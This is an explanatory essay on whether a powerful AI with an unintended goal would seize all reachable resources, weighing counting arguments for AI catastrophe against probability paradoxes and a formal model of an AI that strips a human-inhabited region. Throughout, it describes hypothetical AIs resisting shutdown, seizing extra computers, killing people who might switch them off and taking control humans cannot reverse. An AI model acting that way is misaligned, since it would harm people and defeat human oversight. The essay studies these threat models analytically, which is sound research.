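# Would a powerful AI take all resources or leave them? Counting the possible outcomes and weighing their probabilities

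## What is being compared

Some of the best-known arguments that artificial intelligence could end humanity, or permanently strip it of power, start from the premise that we don't know what a very capable AI would want. Training may have given it a goal that nobody intended. Proponents then compare the possible goals that would lead the AI to take all the matter, energy and space it could reach with those that would lead it to leave nearly all of that alone. The question is how much more likely a powerful AI with an unintended goal would be to take everything than to leave resources unused.

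Proponents usually argue that a powerful AI would be far more likely to take all resources than to leave them, because far more of its possible goals call for taking everything. This is a counting argument, which infers that a feature is likely because more of the possibilities have it. Critics dispute the count, how proponents weight the possibilities, and the claim that an AI's use of resources would lead to disaster.

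### Resource use and human fate

A powerful AI could take all resources without causing a catastrophe, or cause one while leaving resources alone. A catastrophic outcome is human extinction or permanent human disempowerment. A non-consuming outcome is one in which the AI uses at most a negligible share of the resources within its reach. Because the first definition concerns people and the second concerns matter and energy, the two can combine in four ways.

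| | Humans survive and keep control | Catastrophic outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **AI uses nearly all resources within reach** | An AI under human direction turns star after star into a flourishing civilisation | An AI turns all reachable matter, people included, into paperclips |
| **AI uses a negligible share** | An AI with one small task and a built-in penalty for side effects does the task and stops | An AI with a modest goal kills everyone able to switch it off, then leaves the rest of the universe untouched |

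The paperclip maximiser is a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The civilisation-builder and the low-impact AI appear in *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the AI alignment reference website Arbital. The article counts the benevolent superintelligence among the heavy users of resources, since a little more energy would always allow a slightly larger civilisation with slightly longer lives. So even if nearly every possible goal required using everything, we could not tell from that alone what would happen to people.

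The lower right cell is easy to overlook. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives several reasons for a superintelligence to act against humanity. It would want to get resources, to prevent people from shutting it down, and to prevent them from building a rival superintelligence. The last two reasons could apply even to an AI with little use for the stars. An AI could also end up in this cell in a stranger way. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. That goal looks harmless if it covers only the AI's own consumption, but if it covers everyone's, the AI has an obvious reason to remove people.

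An AI that used most of the cosmos but spared Earth would not fit neatly into any one category. People would live, and might govern their planet, but they would have permanently lost everything beyond it. Anyone who estimates the probability of catastrophe has to decide whether that loss counts as disempowerment.

An AI could also use an amount between "nearly all" and "negligible", such as one of the many galaxies within reach, half of the accessible matter, or its share after dividing the universe with competitors. The amount used is a poor guide to whether humans survive. Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, and the Sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in its galaxy. If an AI could reach other galaxies but dismantled only the Solar System, the outcome would count as non-consuming even though everyone would be dead.

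### Goals, utilities and weights

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve other goals. For example, a chess player may want a quiet room because it helps her win. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. An action's outcome is rarely certain, so decision theorists multiply each possible outcome's number by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility. Most of the arguments about powerful AI assume an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility.

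An AI might want only to calculate digits of pi, with one unit of utility for every trillion digits. On the computers it already has, it is certain to reach 10 trillion. If it tries to seize more computers, it has a 30% chance of reaching 100 trillion and a 70% chance that its operators notice and shut it down before it calculates any. The attempt has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30, against 10 for staying put, so the AI makes the attempt. The two options are equal when the chance of success is 10%, so at 5%, where the attempt has an expected utility of only 5, the AI stays put.

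That calculation assumes the goal is known. If the AI's goal is unknown, the calculation also requires a prior for each goal or group of goals, which is the probability assigned to it before considering the evidence in question. The number of possible goals has no obvious limit, so "most goals" means little without a measure, a rule for how much weight each part of the space of possibilities receives. The traditional default is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no known reason to favour one over another, but it does not specify what counts as one possibility.

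Arbital proposes an unusually explicit rule. It writes utility functions as computer programs in some simple language, takes every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long, and discards those too demanding to compute or to plan with. A strategy is "instrumentally convergent" if it looks as though at least 90% of the remaining utility functions would have their best available plan within that strategy. The 90% is judged by eye, because nobody runs the programs. The choice of rule matters because the number of bit strings doubles with each added bit. About half of all strings in that range are exactly 1,000 bits long, so before the filtering, counting each program equally mostly means counting the longest ones allowed.

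In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by supposing that its utility function is generated at random. He requires that swapping utilities between outcomes must not change the probability, and that no region of possible utility functions can have probability zero. Many different probability measures meet both conditions.

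### Where the argument comes from

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) lists several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, and defines them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His example was a robot built to play chess. In the published transcript of his conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he predicted that, unless its designers were very careful, such a robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself and try to steal resources.

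Omohundro reached this conclusion in two steps. First, an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it will drive in circles and never be better off by its own standards. A system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws, and so would come to act as an expected utility maximiser. Second, such a maximiser would recognise that being switched off would stop it from pursuing its goal, as it would stop a chess robot from playing chess, and that space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal. Omohundro added that it would have no built-in concern about whom it hurt while acquiring these resources.

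In the same year, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (Yudkowsky, 2008) pictured the space from which an AI's goals might come, drawing all human minds as a tiny dot inside a vastly larger region of possible minds. Yudkowsky used the picture to caution against generalising, though later writers have used it to suggest how strange an AI could be. He wrote that, among minds that a trillion bits can specify, any claim about all minds has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. This is a strong reason to doubt that every AI would take everything. It does not rule out the claim that most would, although the post gives no measure that would make sense of "most".

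Bostrom (2012) combined the two ideas in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so the thesis does not depend on whether some goals are irrational or wicked in a richer sense. The thesis concerns what is logically possible and leaves open how probable each goal is. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

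Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue the same instrumental goals, because these make almost any final goal more likely to be achieved. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Their objection does not extend to resource acquisition.

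Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi, which he thinks would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. The goal doesn't involve people, but the AI could still have reasons to destroy them, because more computers would let it calculate more digits, people might interfere, and their bodies contain matter it could use. It would cooperate until it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, and then its behaviour would change at once.

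Bostrom also argues that narrow goals offer less protection than they seem to. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use the rest of the cosmos to build defences around that planet and computers to plan better uses of it. Self-replicating probes would make this easy, because expansion would need few further resources from the AI after the first successful probe, so even a marginal benefit could justify it. This reasoning assumes a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious rivals. Bostrom accepts that agents that can't expand easily, or that compete with others of similar power, may not find acquiring resources worthwhile.

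Bostrom drew a much stronger conclusion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes him as holding that existential catastrophe is "the default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence.

### From usefulness to pursuit

Bostrom's 2012 formulation moves within one sentence from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably do. The philosopher David Thorstad objects to that move in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), where he separates three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for existential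 risk depends on the third claim, and in Thorstad's view its defenders have mostly supported the weaker two.

Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. His point is logically correct, but it is weaker as evidence about an AI with an unknown goal, because the counting argument treats values like his as rare among possible goals. The dispute therefore returns to how probable it is that an AI would have any such values.

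An agent with no scruples may still leave resources alone because taking them would use up too much or be too risky. The pi-calculating AI with a 5% chance of success leaves additional computers alone, even though they would be just as useful to it as before. In an early discussion of this point, *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argued that an AI that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of doing so, is less threatening because it would be less likely to win and would have less motive to fight when it could cooperate.

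Arbital accepts part of the objection. To show that most goals converge on a strategy, one has to show that no alternative serves most of them better, not just that the strategy is better than doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, for example, but they won't buy it if they can get one for $400. The article then argues that resource acquisition passes this stricter test. If an unopposed paperclip maximiser could make 10^55 paperclips by spreading as far as possible and absorbing all the matter it reached, it would choose another strategy only if that promised at least as many, and living within human property rights almost certainly would not. This is a good argument about an AI that nobody can stop, but if people might stop the AI, the 10^55 has to be multiplied by its chance of succeeding.

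The idea of usefulness also has a gap. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. One candidate is raising the probability that the goal is fully achieved. This works well for a goal that an agent either achieves or fails to achieve, but less obviously for one that can be achieved to different degrees, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

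### The counting argument in premises

Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence, but says explicitly that it leads to catastrophe only with further premises. These are that developers will find it hard to be confident they have removed an AI's tendency to seek power, and that a superhuman AI with that tendency would be dangerous. The counting argument below includes these premises and separates whether power would be useful to an AI from whether the AI would pursue it.

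1. **Possibility.** A highly capable AI could have almost any final goal.
2. **Weighting.** Some measure over possible goals is a reasonable prior for the goal that an actual AI will have, if nobody succeeds in choosing it.
3. **Usefulness.** Under that measure, most of the weight falls on goals that more resources would always serve better, up to everything within reach.
4. **Pursuit.** For most of that weight, taking the resources also has a higher expected utility than any alternative, once the agent has allowed for costs and risks.
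5. **Success.** A sufficiently powerful AI that tries will succeed, and the result is an AI takeover: the AI, or a group of AIs, gains control that humans cannot reverse.
6. **Human fate.** Taking nearly all resources, or the steps on the way to them, would kill or permanently disempower humanity.

These premises imply that an AI with a goal nobody chose would probably cause a catastrophic outcome, provided that each step allows few enough exceptions. If six steps each held for 90% of the cases that passed the previous one, only about 53% of cases would pass all six.

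Formal results on power-seeking are attempts to prove the premises about usefulness and pursuit. The main proposed exception to the usefulness premise is satiable goals, which are goals that extra resources stop helping with after a certain point. Evidence that satiable goals are common would make it more probable that an AI wouldn't take all resources, but it wouldn't show that people would be safe, because an AI with such a goal might still remove them as a threat.

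The argument depends most on the weighting premise, which has the least support in the founding texts. Arbital explicitly disclaims it, saying that instrumental convergence is a claim about a logical property of the space of possible agents, not about the probability that developers will build any particular kind. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Nobody intended that goal, but it gives the system no evident reason to disempower anyone. An error in setting a goal may leave it close to the intended one, whereas a goal drawn at random from all possible goals would almost never be that close.

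## Why equal weighting gives conflicting answers

The weighting premise needs a rule that turns ignorance about an AI's goal into probabilities. The oldest candidate is the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally probable when we know of no reason to favour one. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921. The philosopher of science Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that Keynes, right after stating the principle, warned that it could lead to contradictions.

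The principle of indifference works well for a die, or for a prize behind one of three doors. But with a die, we also have a physical reason to treat the six faces alike, because manufacturers make it as close to a perfect cube as they can and players roll it hard. The principle requires only that we have "no reason to favour" one outcome. Nothing about an unknown AI's goal gives us a similar physical reason to treat the possible outcomes as equally likely.

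### Dividing the possibilities

Suppose all we know about a future AI is that it will be powerful. Either it consumes the resources within its reach or it does not, and we have no reason to favour either, so the probability that it does not is 1/2. But we could also divide the outcomes into three: it takes all of the resources, part of them, or almost none. The probability of "almost none" is now 1/3, although we have learned nothing new about the AI. If we divide "all" according to whether the AI makes paperclips, computers or monuments, "almost none" falls to 1/5. Someone who prefers a higher figure can leave "all" whole and instead divide "almost none" into an AI that switches itself off, one that does a small task and stops, and one that never acts beyond its own hardware, which raises the total for "almost none" to 3/5.

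Keynes had a simpler example, a book we have not yet seen. It is either red or not red, so equal weighting gives red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue, and the three probabilities add up to more than 1.

The natural fix is to apply the principle only to the finest division available. If two coins are on display, there could be no heads, one head or two, which suggests a probability of 1/3 for each. If we tell the coins apart, there are four cases with a probability of 1/4 each, and anyone who has studied coin tossing will prefer that answer. Norton replies that we prefer it because we picture two fair, independent tosses. If the coins belong to a collector, one probably shows heads and the other tails, so that visitors can see both sides.

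Often there is no finest division of the possibilities. Visible light has wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres, and any interval in that range can be halved again. Equal intervals of wavelength also correspond to unequal intervals of frequency. The band from 400 to 500 nanometres covers 150 terahertz, while the band from 600 to 700 covers about 70. If we give equal intervals of wavelength equal probability, the two bands are equally probable, but if we weight by frequency instead, the first is more than twice as probable.

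Norton also shows that the trouble can arise in a small, finite case. Suppose somebody has picked a square from a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, in rows of one, three, five, three and one. If the five rows are equally probable, the top and bottom squares each have a probability of 1/5, because each is a whole row. Both are in the middle column, so that column has a probability of at least 2/5. But the board looks the same turned on its side, so we have just as much reason to give each column 1/5, including the middle one. We could instead give each square 1/13, but ignorance alone gives no reason to prefer squares to rows or columns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) quotes the engineer Terrence Fine's objection that if we are truly ignorant about some alternatives, we are equally ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions.

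### Bertrand's chords

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in the late 1880s. He considered an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle, and asked how likely a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is to be longer than one of the triangle's sides. Each side passes half a radius from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side if it passes closer to the centre than that.

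- **Uniform angle: 1/3.** Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle. Treat the angle between the chord and the tangent at that corner as uniform between 0 and 180 degrees. The chord is longer than a side when it runs through the inside of the triangle, between 60 and 120 degrees, which is a third of the range.
- **Uniform distance: 1/2.** Fix the chord's direction and treat its distance from the centre as uniform between zero and one radius. Half of those distances are less than half a radius.
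- **Uniform area: 1/4.** Treat the chord's midpoint as uniform over the area inside the circle, so that equal areas have equal probability. The chord is longer than a side when its midpoint lies in an inner circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

The second and third answers differ because a thin ring near the edge of a circle has more area than a ring of the same width near the centre. Giving equal areas equal weight therefore favours chords far from the centre, which are shorter. Bertrand concluded that none of the three answers was right or wrong, and that the question was badly posed. The philosopher Shackel, in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, notes that there are infinitely many ways to match chords with numbers, and thinks that, for any answer from 0 to 1, at least one of these ways would probably produce it.

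### The share of resources an AI uses

The same thing happens with the share of reachable resources that an AI uses. Let f be this share, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything, and suppose an outcome counts as non-consuming if f is below one millionth. If f is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probability of a non-consuming outcome is one in a million.

But we could equally be ignorant about how far the AI spreads. Suppose that it expands from Earth in a sphere, uses everything inside, and finds resources evenly distributed. If it covers a fraction r of the greatest distance it could cover, then f = r³. It uses less than a millionth of the resources if r is less than 1/100, which has a probability of 1% if all values of r are equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example with the same structure, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability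 that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether we treat all lengths, all face areas or all volumes as equally likely.

We could also treat the order of magnitude of f as unknown. Some goals might need a few computers and others a galaxy, so we might give each factor of ten the same probability. If f lies between 10^-30 and 1, the range covers thirty factors of ten. Twenty-four of them are below one millionth, so the probability of a non-consuming outcome is 24/30, or 80%.

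| What we treat as uniform | Probability that f is below one millionth |
|---|---|
| f, between 0 and 1 | 0.0001% |
| Distance covered, with f as its cube | 1% |
| Logarithm of f, between 10^-12 and 1 | 50% |
| Logarithm of f, between 10^-30 and 1 | 80% |
| Logarithm of f, between 10^-60 and 1 | 90% |

These figures are only an illustration. Nobody has evidence that the share used by a real AI would follow any of these distributions, and the lower limits in the last three rows are arbitrary. Some limit is necessary because the logarithm of f has no lowest value, but the choice of limit changes the answer.

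The 80% also includes cases where the AI uses more matter than Earth contains, so it is not the probability that people survive. If the resources within reach were one galaxy of a hundred billion stars like the Sun, Earth would make up about 3 × 10^-17 of them. The same distribution gives a 45% probability that f is below that fraction, and a 35% probability that f is above it but still less than a millionth.

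A defender of the counting argument can reject every row of the table. Bostrom's argument that even a marginal benefit could justify expansion would concentrate much of the probability at or near f = 1, which none of these distributions does. That may be right, but it depends on what goals are like and how easily an AI could expand, not on equal weighting.

### An endless list of goals

The share f is a single number, but the list of possible goals is endless. An AI might want to make exactly one paperclip, or two, or three. In principle, we could list every goal that a finite text can describe, ordering the texts by length and then alphabetically. Mathematicians call such a list countably infinite.

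No probability distribution can treat all the goals on an infinite list equally. If each goal had the same positive probability, enough of them would add up to more than 1. At one in a billion each, a billion and one goals would be too many. If each had a probability of zero, the total would be zero, but the probability that the AI has one of these goals should be 1. The zero case relies on countable additivity, the standard rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of separate cases add up to the probability of the whole list. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected that rule. Shackel accepts that we may have to reject it too, but warns that doing so could leave us with an impoverished theory of probability.

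Even if we gave up the rule, we still would not know what share of goals are non-consuming. Suppose there are infinitely many goals of each kind. If we list them alternately, half of the goals up to any even-numbered point are non-consuming. If we instead list one non-consuming goal after every nine consuming ones, the share settles at a tenth, even though the list still includes every goal. So when there are infinitely many goals, "most goals" has no meaning until someone chooses how to order or weight them.

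Arbital's rule, which counts programs of 20 to 1,000 bits equally, avoids the problem by cutting the list off. Another approach keeps the whole list and gives less weight to longer descriptions. In a simple version, the one-bit descriptions share a weight of 1/2, the two-bit descriptions share 1/4, the three-bit descriptions share 1/8, and so on, so the weights add up to 1. Within each length we divide the weight equally, so each n-bit description gets 2^(-2n). We can discard any string that describes no goal and scale up the remaining weights so they add up to 1 again.

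The result now depends on the language of the descriptions. If "fill the universe with paperclips" takes 25 bits in each of two languages, "leave alone whatever you don't need" might take 10 bits in the first, which has a short term for it, and 40 in the second. The odds are then about a billion to one in favour of the AI that leaves things alone in the first language, and about a billion to one in favour of the paperclips in the second. The length of a description can differ only by a limited amount between two general-purpose programming languages, because a program of fixed length can translate any description from one to the other. But even with a 100-bit translator, a goal's weight can change by a factor of 2^200, before any rescaling.

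The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met the same difficulty when he tried to derive probabilities from logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his method with three individuals and one property, which we can apply to three AIs that each either take everything or leave it. There are eight combinations, so weighting them equally gives a probability of 1/8 that all three leave it. Carnap's preferred method gives equal weight to each possible number of AIs that leave it (none, one, two or three), which makes the probability 1/4. The choice also affects what we can learn from seeing the first AI leave everything. If we weight the combinations equally, the probability that the second AI does the same stays at 1/2. With Carnap's weighting, it rises to 2/3. Infinitely many other weightings would also let us learn from the first AI, and all of them depend on which properties the language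 has words for.

### Appeals to symmetry

In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that Bertrand's question does have a single right answer, 1/2. He agreed that indifference between events is dangerous, because we choose the events by intuition. He wanted to apply indifference to whole problems instead, so that if we know the same things in two problems, we assign the same probabilities in both. Bertrand did not specify the size or position of his circle, so if his question has a definite answer, it can't depend on either.

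Jaynes first required the distribution to look the same for a smaller circle with the same centre. The probability that a chord passes within a distance r of the centre must then be (r/R)^q, where R is the circle's radius and q is a positive number, so the probability of a longer chord is (1/2)^q. The uniform-angle method doesn't fit this formula, so Jaynes rejected it. Uniform distance corresponds to q = 1 and uniform area to q = 2. He then required the distribution to stay the same if the circle moves slightly to one side, which is true only for q = 1. He and a colleague tested the result by tossing broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and the lengths of 128 chords matched his prediction closely.

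However, the symmetries alone don't settle the matter. Drory (2015) showed in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* that they lead to all three of Bertrand's answers, depending on how we pick the chord. Suppose we throw a dart with a straw pivoting on it, then turn the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of a chord. If the circle moves, the dart stays where it landed and the chord changes. Requiring that position shouldn't matter then makes the dart equally likely to land anywhere in the circle, which gives an answer of 1/4. If we instead spin a needle at the centre to choose a point on the circle, then spin it again at that point to choose a direction, the answer is 1/3. Drory concludes that Jaynes had the order backwards, since his mathematics already described tossing straws and an experiment with tossed straws could be expected to confirm it.

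The approach gives even less help with an AI's use of resources. We could similarly require that the distribution of f look the same, after rescaling, if we consider only the AIs whose f is below some cap. Then the probability that f is below one millionth is (1/1,000,000)^q. That is one in a million if q = 1, 1% if q = 1/3, and about 80% if q = 0.016. We would need a second symmetry to fix q, and there is no obvious counterpart to moving the circle. Jaynes could not see how to apply his method to a similar puzzle about a mixture of wine and water. He suggested that the puzzle might leave too much unspecified for any distribution to respect every symmetry, and the question of what an unknown AI would want leaves far more unspecified.

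Jaynes's experiment also depended on the straws being tossed without skill. He pointed out that a sufficiently precise machine could toss them to produce any distribution of chords. AI developers are trying to give their systems particular goals, even if they do it poorly, so a symmetry argument would apply only to the extent that their efforts don't affect which goals the systems end up with.

Physicists could not have worked out the right way to count arrangements of particles in advance by reasoning from ignorance. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states, and we give every possible arrangement equal weight. If we tell the particles apart, there are four arrangements, and the probability that both are in the first state is 1/4. If we don't, there are three arrangements, and the probability is 1/3. If two particles can never share a state, the probability is zero. According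 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, photons follow the second rule, electrons follow the third, and no known particle follows the first.

### Whether almost any measure would do

Defenders of counting arguments can grant all of this and reply that the choice of measure hardly matters, because almost any reasonable measure gives human-friendly goals a tiny share unless somebody builds human values into the measure. In an online debate in 2026, one defender argued that if the internal numbers of enormous neural networks were set at random, some fraction of the networks would be superintelligent, and a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly.

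I'd grant the defenders something here.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks Bertrand's paradox makes an AI as likely to be friendly as not. Any simple measure that isn't designed around a detailed goal, such as human flourishing or filling the world with one particular kind of statue, will give that goal little weight.

The reply is much weaker as a claim about resources. A non-consuming AI need not be friendly, and "use little" is a far less detailed requirement than "look after people". The logarithmic distribution contains no information about human values, yet it still gives a non-consuming outcome a probability of 80%.

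The phrase "almost any measure" is also a problem, because it requires counting measures. Shackel considers a rule he calls meta-indifference, under which we average all the measures with equal weight if we don't know which is right. But weighting them equally requires a measure over measures. There are infinitely many of those too, and some of them conflict, so the same paradox arises again. A defender could avoid this by naming a limited family of measures and showing that friendly goals get a small share under each. That would be a real result, but the defender would still have to explain why the family includes the process that produces actual AIs.

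A critic in the 2026 debate tested the reply with a biological comparison. The critic suggested that, of all the possible genomes that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs, and most would produce something like a blob of brain. Going by that count, animals this intelligent should almost never have legs, yet legs are common among them. Legs helped animals survive and reproduce, so evolution repeatedly selected for them rather than drawing genomes at random.

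Nobody has counted the genomes, but the comparison shows that a feature can be extremely rare among the possibilities and common among the results. It doesn't show that friendly AI is likely, because that would require neural-network training to favour friendly goals as natural selection favoured legs. The critic held that we don't know how hard that is to arrange. Selection could also make resource-hungry goals more common than a count suggests. In *counting arguments and ai*, the blogger segyges draws a related parallel with creationists, who calculate the chance of all the information in a genome appearing at once and leave out the small steps that built it up.

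Defenders can accept the comparison and treat the count as a starting point to revise with later evidence. One defender illustrated this with what they said were the first numbers that came to mind. A random superintelligent network might have one chance in 10^9999 of being friendly, rising to about 20% if developers built it on an already trained model, and perhaps 50% after further training. If these numbers are even roughly right, the final probability depends almost entirely on what we believe about training, and very little on the count.

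*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* goes further and argues that all such arguments misuse the principle of indifference. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies by asking what we should do instead. If we know only that Bob went to a restaurant, and a rough count favours Chinese ones, it seems sensible to give a substantial probability to his having chosen one of those. Being agnostic will often mean giving substantial probability to things that turn out to be false. This is a fair defence of rough counts in general, but restaurants are separate places and we know a good deal about how people choose between them, whereas goals don't come divided up in advance.

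Nora Belrose, defending the essay, thinks the most plausible way to save the count is a restricted principle of indifference from the philosopher Michael Huemer. It applies only to the most basic variables, the ones that explain the others. If the cube factory's machines set the length of a side, for example, and the volume follows from it, we should apply indifference to length. To use this principle for AI, we would have to treat an AI's goal as basic, but it is more naturally seen as a product of training.

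### Doing without a single probability

Some critics conclude that complete ignorance shouldn't lead to a single number. They would use imprecise probabilities, which represent an opinion by a range, perhaps from 0 to 1. Norton also thinks ordinary probabilities can't express ignorance, though he accepts that we shouldn't prefer one possibility to another without a reason. In his alternative, every outcome that is neither certain nor impossible gets the same degree of support, however we divide the possibilities. For example, "takes all", "takes part" and "takes all or part" would have equal support, whereas the ordinary probability of the last would be the sum of the other two.

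Our choices don't always reveal precise probabilities, though a common objection holds that they do. Suppose somebody offers you a bet that wins you a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone and loses you one cent if it does, and that you could somehow collect or pay in either case. Nearly everyone would accept, but accepting shows only that you put the chance of survival above about one in a hundred billion, which leaves a very wide range open. Someone with imprecise probabilities can accept a bet this lopsided and still decline bets near even odds.

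The more serious problem is that a range of starting probabilities can be too wide for evidence to narrow. Evidence that is a thousand times more probable if AIs leave resources alone than if they take them multiplies the odds that they leave resources alone by a thousand. But if the range includes every starting probability between 0 and 1, it still stretches from 0 to 1 afterwards. To learn anything, we have to exclude some of the extreme starting probabilities, and for that we need information about how AIs get their goals.

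## A model universe with a region the AI does not care about

We can settle part of the question without assigning probabilities to an AI's possible goals, by assuming a particular goal and working out what the AI would do. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) does this with a small mathematical model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the dangers of advanced AI. The paper is partly a response to the physicist Frank Tipler, who had claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone.

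### How the model works

The universe consists of a finite number of regions. At each time step, every region is in one of a finite number of states, and the AI picks an action for each region. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the AI's action there.

The AI also has a pool of resources, which it can divide among the regions at each step. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use up those resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources the AI doesn't send out stay in the pool. Resources can be energy, matter, or machines and techniques that turn some resources into others. To represent space travel, we can specify that the AI's actions have no effect in a distant region until it has spent certain resources on getting there.

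Apart from these movements of resources, nothing that happens in one region affects another. The utility function has the same structure. Each region gets a number that depends only on its state at the end, and the AI's total utility is the sum:

U = U₁(final state of region 1) + U₂(final state of region 2) + … + Uₙ(final state of region n)

The AI knows all the rules and chooses a plan with the highest possible total. It is indifferent to a region if that region's number is the same whatever state the region ends up in. It acts in such a region only to get resources for use elsewhere.

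### The theorem

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action "null" if it produces no new resources. The name is a little misleading, because a null action can still change the region. For example, burning down a forest without gaining any resources is a null action, but picking up a fallen branch for fuel is not, because the branch is a new resource.

A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region in which every step returns the resources it used and at least one step yields something new. The term is meant to cover things like solar panels, which take energy to make and return it later. Strictly, a panel that takes a year to return that energy meets the definition only if we treat the whole year as one step.

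Call the region where people live H, and suppose the AI is indifferent to it. Let u be the most utility the AI can get from all the other regions without any new resources from H. The main theorem is that every optimal plan includes at least one non-null action in H, provided that there is a cheap lunch in H and a plan for the other regions that meet three conditions:

1. The cheap lunch uses only resources that the plan for the other regions leaves free.
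2. The cheap lunch supplies the extra resources that this plan needs, by the time it needs them.
3. The plan gets more than u from the other regions.

The proof is short. If a plan takes nothing new from H, the AI could carry out the rest of it without H, so it gets at most u from the other regions. With the cheap lunch, it gets more than u from them. The AI is indifferent to H, so H contributes the same amount in both cases. A plan that takes nothing new from H therefore can't be optimal. The authors say that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

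They also prove a version for an AI that cares somewhat about H. In this version, the plan for the other regions has to get more than u + D, where D is the largest difference that the state of H can make to the AI's utility. The AI then takes something from H even if it dislikes the result there.

### A factory and a valley

Suppose an AI runs a factory and wants as many paperclips as possible in the factory at the end. Each paperclip takes one unit of energy, and the AI has 100 units. People live in a nearby valley, which contains another 60 units. The AI doesn't care what happens in the valley. It also owns a digger that the factory doesn't need. Each trip to the valley is a "cheap lunch", because the AI gets the digger back along with 10 units of energy.

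Without the valley, the AI can make 100 paperclips, so u is 100. With all the valley's energy, it can make 160. The theorem guarantees only that the AI makes at least one trip, but in this example every trip adds ten paperclips, so it makes all six trips. The table shows what happens if we change one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Utility if the AI leaves the valley alone | Highest utility if it uses the valley | Optimal plan |
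|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 160 (six trips) | Empty the valley |
| Each trip burns 12 units of energy | 100 | 98 (one trip) | Leave it alone |
| An untouched valley is worth 80 to the AI, and a disturbed one nothing | 180 | 160 (six trips) | Leave it alone |
| Only the first 100 paperclips count | 100 | 100 | Either |

In practice, each trip would probably burn more energy as the easily reached energy ran out. If the first trip burned 2 units and each later trip burned 3 more than the one before, the first three trips would gain 8, 5 and 2 units, and the fourth would lose 1. The AI would stop after three trips and leave half the valley's energy, but the people might need more than that.

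Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that stripping Earth would take more resources than it yields. They cite estimates that a square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10^8 joules in living matter. Burning everything that grows on the land would therefore yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, so the land's lasting value is in the sunlight it receives. But these figures cover only what an AI could gain, and the argument also needs an estimate of the resources it would have to use, including those needed to overcome resistance.

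Their answer to Tipler is that abundance elsewhere isn't enough to protect the valley. If a mountain near the factory held a million units of energy, an AI with time to mine both would still empty the valley, because it prefers 1,000,160 paperclips to 1,000,100. This holds as long as the AI has time for both, but if the digger could make only six trips before the factory closed, and each trip to the mountain brought back 30 units, all six would go to the mountain.

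**Valuing the region as it is.** The valley is safe in the table because its value to the AI, 80, exceeds the 60 extra paperclips, but it would not be safe if the AI valued it at 50. The outcome also depends on how quickly that value falls. I assumed that the first trip destroys all of it. If the first two trips each reduced it by only 5, the AI would make at least those two, since each would bring in 10 paperclips.

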